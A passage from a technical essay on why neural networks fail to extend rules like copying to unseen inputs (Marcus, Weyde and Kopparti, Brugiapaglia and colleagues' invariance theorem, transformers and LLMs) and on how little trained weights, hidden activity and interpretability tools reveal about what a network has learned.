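Marcus concluded that such networks cannot extend a rule like copying outside the "training space", the set of inputs whose feature values all occurred in training. For a linear layer, a more accurate test of whether copying extends to an input is whether the input lies in the span of the training items, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. In one of Marcus's examples, the training items are (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). The input (1,1,1) is inside the training space, because each position held a 1 in some training item, but it is outside the span. A layer trained by the delta rule from zero weights would return (2/3, 2/3, 4/3). Every linear solution reproduces (0,0,0), even though this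 input is outside the training space because the last position never held a 0.

To test whether these networks fail because they have had far less experience than people, Marcus trained one to copy all the ten-digit numbers, so that every input had been active, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It still failed to reverse odd numbers. Elman, whose sentence-predicting network was one of those Marcus had criticised, replied in 1998 with a case in which such a network does generalise. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, answered that this case stayed within the training space and, unlike copying, didn't require a different output for every input.

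The chapter also describes networks that do learn to copy. If a single input neuron represents a number by its level of activity, and one weight connects it to a single linear output, a few examples are enough to set the weight to 1. The network then copies every number, including those it was never trained on, because it reuses the same weight, as a convolutional layer does.

### Abstract patterns with familiar symbols

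In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn such rules. The infants heard two minutes of three-syllable sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", or ABB, such as "ga ti ti". They then listened longer to sequences of new syllables that broke the pattern they had heard. A simple recurrent network, which processes one syllable at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones, did not learn the rule.

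In *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, Weyde and Kopparti repeated the test with four common types of network, trained with Adam on sequences of letters. Each letter had its own input neuron. When the test letters were new, the networks that had to predict the last letter never got it right, although guessing would have been right 8.3 per cent of the time. They mostly predicted letters from the training set.

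Weyde and Kopparti then used the same twelve letters for training and testing, which ruled out inactive inputs as the explanation. If "ded" was in the test set, "ede" was in the training or validation set. The networks had to tell sequences of this form from others. They classified all the training sequences correctly but scored 50 per cent on the test set, the same as guessing. Frozen weights are therefore only part of the problem. Nothing in these networks marks the d in one position and the d in another as the same letter. When Weyde and Kopparti added units that compare positions directly, the networks learned the rules perfectly.

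### A proof that some inputs must look alike

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, proved a theorem about this kind of failure. In their main example, a network learns to rate two-letter words 1 if the letters match, as in AA, and 0 if they don't, as in AG. Y and Z never occur in training, and the question is whether the network will rate YY above YZ.

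Let L(D, w) be the rating of the word w after training on the dataset D. Let τ be the transformation that exchanges Y and Z in the second position and leaves everything else alone, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

```
τ(D) = D                       the dataset does not change
L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)        transforming both the dataset and the
                               test word does not change the rating
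```

The proof takes one line:

```
L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)
```

YY and YZ therefore get the same rating. When the starting weights are random, their ratings have the same distribution over many runs. A single network may rate YY higher by chance, but another is just as likely to rate it lower.

The dataset satisfies the first assumption because it contains neither Y nor Z. Whether the second holds depends on the optimiser and on how we encode the letters as numbers. The first layer uses an input w only through the product Cw, where C is its weight matrix. If we rotate or reflect all the inputs, making the opposite change to C leaves this product the same. Under SGD the gradients change in the same way as the inputs, so the whole training run is equivalent to the original, provided that the distribution of starting weights is the same in every direction, as it is for independent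 Gaussian weights of equal variance.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues could prove the assumption for Adam only when the transformation reorders the input numbers or changes their signs, because a general rotation changes Adam's steps.

The experiments tested three ways of encoding the letters on networks with one to three hidden layers, trained with SGD. The training words were AA, BB and so on up to XX, plus 48 words with two different letters. Each experiment had 40 runs.

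| Encoding of each letter | Covered for SGD | Covered for Adam | Result with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 26 numbers is 1, the rest 0 | yes | yes | no generalisation |
| random vectors at right angles to each other | yes | no | no generalisation |
| three of 26 numbers are 1, the rest 0 | no | no | YY and ZZ rated higher on average than YZ and ZY |

Recurrent networks trained with Adam showed a similar pattern, with a weaker advantage for the overlapping encoding. They also failed on the perpendicular random vectors, which the theorem for Adam does not cover, so a network can fail to learn the rule even where the theorem does not apply.

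In the three-neuron network, reflecting inputs in the data plane leaves both training items unchanged but turns m into −m. By the theorem, networks trained by SGD from Gaussian weights must have the same distribution of outputs for m and −m. Since the network is linear, these outputs are also opposites of each other, so their average is zero, which agrees with the average solution P. The theorem does not cover Adam, because the reflection mixes the three coordinates. Training with Adam from zeros gives a nonzero output for m = (1, −1, −1), about (−0.35, 0.50, 0.50), but every sign is wrong.

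Overlapping encodings help because a new letter then shares active inputs with familiar ones. Brugiapaglia and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits. One network assigned each image a probability for each of the ten digits, and another used two such lists to judge whether the digits matched. The matching network trained only on the digits 0 to 7. It generalised better to 8 and 9 when the classifier had made one pass through its training data rather than twelve. A well-trained classifier puts nearly all the probability on one digit, so its output is close to the one-hot encoding that makes generalisation impossible.

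Overlap doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the vectors for the training letters leave at least two perpendicular directions unused, we can take a vector along each, α and β, and feed in the artificial words (α, α) and (α, β). Networks trained with SGD give both words the same distribution of ratings, although α and β need not represent real letters.

### Suitable starting connections and earlier training

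The theorem assumes starting weights that favour no direction. *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2018) argues that infants don't start in such a state, and that a model of infant learning shouldn't either. The paper uses an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the connections to the output.

Their pre-wiring was a delay line, a chain of layers that passes each syllable along for several time steps. Each layer connects to the next through an identity matrix, with weights of 1 between corresponding neurons and 0 elsewhere. A tanh function at each layer makes the stored activity fade slightly with every step. In some runs they added a little noise to these connections. The network still had to learn which stored syllable to use.

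They pre-trained in 100 rounds, each starting from the previous round's final weights. After every round they replaced one A syllable and one B syllable with new ones, so a solution that worked only for the current syllables would soon fail. The test syllables never appeared in training.

The network predicted the last syllable with high accuracy on both patterns only when it had both the delay line and pre-training. With the delay line alone, accuracy rarely exceeded 12 per cent on ABA tests or 20 per cent on ABB tests. With pre-training alone, it was close to zero for ABA and mostly around 20 per cent for ABB.

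This shows that networks trained by gradient descent can avoid the failure, but it doesn't refute the argument about inactive inputs. Alhama and Zuidema encoded syllables by phonetic features, which new syllables can share with old ones. They also pre-trained each network on the same pattern they later tested, and left unrelated patterns for future work. Marcus could reply that the delay line supplies the copying operation that ordinary networks lack. Alhama and Zuidema answer that the network still has to learn to use it, and they accept that their model may be compatible with both positions.

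The delay line alone often produced a statistically significant difference between sequences that fitted the pattern and sequences that broke it, even though its predictions were mostly wrong. Infants whose listening times differ between the two kinds of sequence may likewise have noticed a difference without learning a general rule.

Earlier training can also help with images. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) that certain pre-trained transformers could learn to judge whether two objects were the same, with nearly perfect accuracy on new kinds of images. The models generalised best after further training on abstract shapes without colour or texture.

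### Transformers and language models

Attention lets a transformer compare the vectors at different positions, so it can detect that two positions hold the same symbol even if the symbol is new. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that this is enough for a wide one-layer transformer, with only its final weights trained, to learn tasks such as judging whether two symbols are equal. Its error on unseen symbols shrinks towards zero as the number of examples and the variety of symbols grow. They also proved that fully connected networks trained with SGD or Adam fail on such tasks, however much data they receive.

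Copying is harder for transformers than comparing. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers that represent symbols by very long vectors fail to copy a symbol they have never seen. In each attention head, the product of two weight matrices determines what the head passes on from the positions it attends to. Adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix to this product solves the copying task and requires only one extra parameter per head. As in the three-neuron network, ordinary training did not produce the identity in the unseen directions, so the designers had to provide it.

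Large language models do well on abstract patterns made of familiar symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports a test of Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-weight language model, on ABA and ABB patterns made of random tokens (words and word fragments). After two examples, the model completed 95 per cent of the sequences correctly. Because the tokens were chosen at random, the model could not have relied on familiar combinations. But the tokens all came from the model's vocabulary, so it had probably been trained on most or all of them. The test is therefore closer to Weyde and Kopparti's experiment with shared letters than to Marcus's with odd numbers.

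A stricter test keeps some tokens out of some positions in the pattern during training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports experiments that include tokens restricted to one role and a test set that reverses the roles. These tokens still appear in training, whereas the copying theorem covers tokens that never do. Success on familiar tokens is no evidence that a model can copy a token it was never trained on.

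## What can be read from learned weights?

Researchers often inspect a trained network's weights or internal activity to find out what it has learned. Krause and Reimann drew the strong conclusion from their three-neuron matrices that trained weights represent the symmetry group of the training set, and so the relations between its items.

### The symmetry claim

For the items (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), as for Krause and Reimann's other training set, the only rearrangement in the symmetry group that moves anything is the swap of neurons 2 and 3. Let Π be the matrix that swaps the second and third entries of a vector. A network respects the swap if swapping these entries in the input always swaps them in the output, so that WΠ = ΠW. The weights then have the pattern

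```
      a   b   b
W =   c   d   e
      c   e   d
```

Krause and Reimann assume that every autoassociator respects the swap. This is true on the data plane, because the swap turns each training item into the other and the network reproduces both. Outside the plane, it is an extra condition that a solution W = I + u·m meets only if u₂ = u₃.

The endpoint formula, W∞ = P + W₀(I − P), shows when SGD produces the pattern. The term P always has it, because the swap maps the data plane to itself. The term W₀(I − P) has it only if the second and third entries of W₀n are equal. This is true when the starting weights are all zeros or all ones. It is almost never true when they are random, and both printed random runs break the pattern.

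Krause and Reimann point out that averaging over random starts restores the pattern, but this depends on how they drew the starting weights. If the weights into neuron 2 had a higher mean than those into neuron 3, the average would break the pattern too.

The starting matrices of all zeros and all ones already have the pattern, because all six rearrangements of three neurons leave them unchanged. Training removes the four symmetries that the data lack, so the final weights in these runs show the data's symmetry group. But a run that starts at the identity keeps all six.

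The weights can also have a symmetry that the training set lacks. For example, if the training items are (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), swapping the last two positions turns the first item into (0,0,1), which is not in the set. The group therefore contains only the rearrangement that changes nothing. But these items span the same plane as Krause and Reimann's second training set, (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The data-determined part of the weights reflects the span of the items, so SGD from zeros reaches the same matrix for both sets, and that matrix has the swap pattern.

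Krause and Reimann extend the claim to nonlinear networks, but their error table contradicts it. A network with the pattern must make equal errors on (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), since swapping the last two entries turns one into the other. Their tanh network made a clearly larger error on (1,1,0).

### What all solutions share

Every solution reproduces every input in the data plane, so two of its eigenvalues are 1. In each row, the data fix the sum of the first and second weights and the sum of the first and third. In row 1, both sums are 1.

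Everything else can vary, including the third eigenvalue, 1 + u₁ − u₂ − u₃, and its eigenvector, u. The table gives both for the printed matrices.

| Solution | Third eigenvalue | Angle between its eigenvector and the unseen direction |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, all zeros | 0 | 0° |
| Adam, all zeros | −0.45 | 3° |
| SGD, all ones | 0.33 | 55° |
| Adam, all ones | 0.35 | 47° |
| SGD, first random start | −0.05 | 3° |
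| SGD, second random start | 0.13 | 26° |

Krause and Reimann describe the third eigenvector as roughly perpendicular to the data plane. That description fits the runs whose weights started at or near zero, but not those whose weights all started at one.

Under the delta rule, the third eigenvalue equals nᵀW₀n, so it depends on the starting weights W₀ and the unseen direction n, not on anything the network learned. Under Adam, it also depends on the path the weights take during training. On the same data, Adam gave an eigenvalue of −0.45 when started from zeros and 0.35 from another start. Someone who had only the first matrix might interpret the −0.45 as a mechanism for correcting damaged patterns, because it shrinks and reverses any departure from the plane.

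In larger layers the data can determine a much smaller share. In the one-layer network trained on a single 784-pixel image, the data fix only one eigenvalue at 1, and under the delta rule the other 783 come from the starting weights.

### Subtracting the starting weights

Anyone who has saved the starting weights can subtract them. For the delta rule, the learned change is

```
ΔW = W∞ − W₀ = (I − W₀)P
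```

Its rows all lie in the data plane, so its rank is at most two. But it still depends on the start, because training has to correct whatever the starting weights did to the training items. From zeros the change is P. From ones it is

```
−2/3  −1/3  −1/3
 −1     0    −1
 −1    −1     0
```

With Adam, the change need not stay in the data plane. From zeros, Adam's change has rank three.

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, applied this subtraction to recurrent networks of 256 tanh neurons, which they trained with Adam on three tasks from neuroscience. Depending on the task, a network had to remember the signs of the latest pulses on two channels, judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue picked out, or compare two pulses separated by a delay. The researchers then kept W₀ and replaced ΔW with its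 best approximation of a given rank. The lowest rank that brought the loss below 5 per cent of its initial value was between 2 and 10 for all three tasks.

The result also held for a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Adding a rank-10 approximation of the weight changes to the starting weights gave the full training accuracy. Approximating the complete weight matrices instead required more than half of the 256 dimensions.

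The low-rank change depends on the starting weights, however. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and added the same ΔW, performance collapsed unless the starting weights had been very weak. Their analysis of a linear network attributes this to the gradient, which contains the input and readout vectors after the starting weights have transformed them. The learned change therefore becomes matched to those particular weights, which amplify its effect.

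A network can learn low-rank weights even when the task doesn't require them. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear recurrent network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. Gradient descent from small weights finds a rank-one solution, which holds the number in a single slowly fading pattern of activity. The best solutions for keeping total activity low have a high rank. They pass a weak signal along a chain of many patterns and amplify it just in time for the readout. Both kinds of network do the task perfectly, so the low rank comes from gradient descent's bias towards small weights.

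### Same function, different hidden activity

Hidden layers add another ambiguity. Researchers often compare networks with each other, or with brains, by calculating a similarity matrix, which holds the dot product between the hidden activity patterns for every pair of items. Renumbering the hidden neurons or rotating their activity doesn't change this matrix.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied two-layer linear networks that learn the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly. If two such networks solve the task with the smallest possible weights, their similarity matrices are identical, even though individual neurons respond differently. Networks with small random starting weights came close to this. When the starting weights were large, pairs of networks learned the same function but had different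 similarity matrices.

The table compares three ways a three-neuron network with a hidden layer of three neurons can compute the projection solution P, showing how much the weights can vary without changing the solution. The last column is proportional to the extra error from random noise in the weights, with the noise suitably scaled for each layer.

| Hidden layer | Cosine between the two items' activity | Sum of squared weights | Sensitivity to weight noise |
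|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights (both layers equal to P) | 0.50 | 4 | 6 |
| Least sensitive to weight noise | 0.27 | 4.31 | 5.46 |
| One neuron for each item | 0 | 5.33 | 6 |

All three networks give the same output as each other for any given input. But an analyst looking at the hidden activity would conclude that one network treats the items as half alike and that another treats them as unrelated.

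Saxe and colleagues also derived that, in the solution with the smallest weights, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the similarity matrix of the hidden activity. Their derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs, but the three-neuron items overlap. For these items, this relation holds in the network that is least sensitive to weight noise but not in the one with the smallest weights.

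Braun and colleagues found that requiring a two-layer linear network to be robust to noise in its weights determines its similarity matrix. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not, because both depend only on the function that the layers compute together. Two systems' similarity matrices may therefore match because both systems have small or noise-robust weights, rather than because they compute the same function.

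They also tested a common method that uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on the type of solution in each network, and less on whether the two computed the same function. Networks with arbitrary hidden activity predicted others well because their activity covered more dimensions.

For a nonlinear example, they took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that had learned to classify handwritten digits, and adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. This did not change the predicted label of any training image. The example shows what is possible rather than what usually happens, since ordinary training from small weights had given the network activity that reflected the digit classes, and producing the elephants took a special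 optimisation procedure.

### Recurrent networks trained many times

In the three-neuron network, the solutions form one continuous family. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found separate groups of solutions in a network of two neurons and four weights. Its activity starts at (1,0) and must be at (0,1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 copies from random weights. Some settled near the target, some kept cycling past it, and others passed through it and faded to zero. The loss measures activity only at time 10, so it doesn't distinguish between these behaviours. Some solutions form a continuous family and others are isolated. Turner and colleagues traced the type of solution back to the starting weights.

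They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 neurons, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. Four types of solution accounted for 93 per cent of the networks. The differences between the types became clear when the researchers tested intervals outside the trained range. Activity within the trained range predicted the type only partly, with a score of 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

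Architecture changed how common each type was. The most common type among networks with gated neurons (GRUs) never appeared in the 400 ordinary networks. The amount of variation also depended on the task. In a fourth task, where the context determined which of two signals the network had to add up, the solutions were all of the same type and differed only in degree.

The largest comparison is *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), by Huang, Singh and colleagues. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 for each condition, on four tasks: memory, comparing pulses, generating waves and tracking position. After training, the average error was below 2 per cent of its initial value on every task. They then compared how the networks' activity developed over time, how far apart their weights were, and how much their errors varied on trials or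 delays twice as long as in training.

| What increases | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for high rank or many nonzero weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning means that training reshapes the network's hidden activity instead of relying on its initial random responses. It normally weakens as networks get larger, so Huang and colleagues held it constant when they varied size.

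The differences in activity between networks were larger than measurement noise. When the researchers split one network's activity into two halves, the distance between the halves was on average about a tenth of the distance between networks. On the simplest version of the memory task, the distance between halves ranged from 0.011 to 0.013.

The weight results are harder to interpret. The distance measure allows for renumbering neurons, but not for reversing the sign of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which also leaves the function unchanged. The measure also grows when the weights grow. Harder tasks moved the weights farther from their random starts, which alone could explain some of the increase in distance. The error measure also treats two networks as alike if they fail equally badly in different ways.

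In a later article with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) draw on these findings to recommend larger networks, weight penalties or harder tasks for finding mechanisms that networks share. They recommend smaller networks or weaker feature learning for modelling differences between individual animals.

The first part of this advice needs some caution, because a penalty can make runs agree for reasons that have little to do with the task. In the three-neuron network, weak weight decay brings every start close to P, while a zero diagonal forces every start to the same other matrix. The runs in either group would look consistent because the penalty or constraint selects one of the solutions that fit the data.

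### Comparing runs and testing unseen directions

Trained weights only partly reflect the task. In the three-neuron network, the data determine six numbers, and the starting weights and the optimiser determine the other three. In networks with hidden layers, this division is harder to calculate, so an analyst has to look for it by experiment.

The simplest method is to compare several runs. Subtracting Krause and Reimann's second random-start matrix from their first gives

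```
0.130  −0.130  −0.130
0.196  −0.196  −0.196
0.110  −0.110  −0.110
```

Every row is a multiple of (1, −1, −1), so two trained matrices are enough to find the unseen direction, even without the training data. The same method works for a linear layer of any size with independent random starts. In networks with hidden layers, weights from different runs don't correspond one to one, so comparing outputs, or quantities that changes to the hidden layer don't affect, is safer.

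The runs also have to differ enough. SGD from all zeros gives P every time. From random starts with a standard deviation of 0.05, each final weight varies by only about 0.03. An analyst who changed only the random seed might think the data had determined all nine weights, when the starts were nearly the same. Changing the scale of the starting weights and the optimiser would expose the mistake.

The properties worth reporting are those that persist across such changes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, the neurons behind the slow theta rhythm were largely independent of the others in most training runs, while the relations between the faster rhythms varied. A single run could not have shown which of these properties was consistent.

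Tools for interpreting networks need the same check. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, usually the internal activity of a larger model, using only a few features at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the features found with different random seeds. The share with a match in the other run fell from 91.8 per cent with 512 features to 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a language model's weights into components, raises the possibility that many decompositions are equally good and equally faithful to the network.

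Agreement on the training data reveals little about the undetermined part of a solution, so an analyst should also test inputs that were left out of training. For the three-neuron network, the most informative input is m, because the output, m + 3u, reveals all three free numbers at once. In recurrent networks, longer delays or intervals can serve the same purpose, as they did for Turner and colleagues.

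No test of outputs can distinguish two networks that compute the same function, but further training can. Consider two networks with one weight per layer. The first has weights 1 and 1, and the second has weights 2 and ½, so both multiply their input by 1. If the target changes, the product of the weights moves at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum is 2 in the first network and 4.25 in the second, so the second starts to adapt about twice as fast.

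Ger and Barak (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* with two linear recurrent networks that had the same hidden activity and the same outputs, even when the inputs were noisy. Four numbers determine what such a network computes, and six others affect only how it learns. The two networks had the same first four numbers but differed in some of the other six. When both were trained on a new task, the error stalled for a while in only one of them. Since this test changes the weights, it should be run on a copy of the network.
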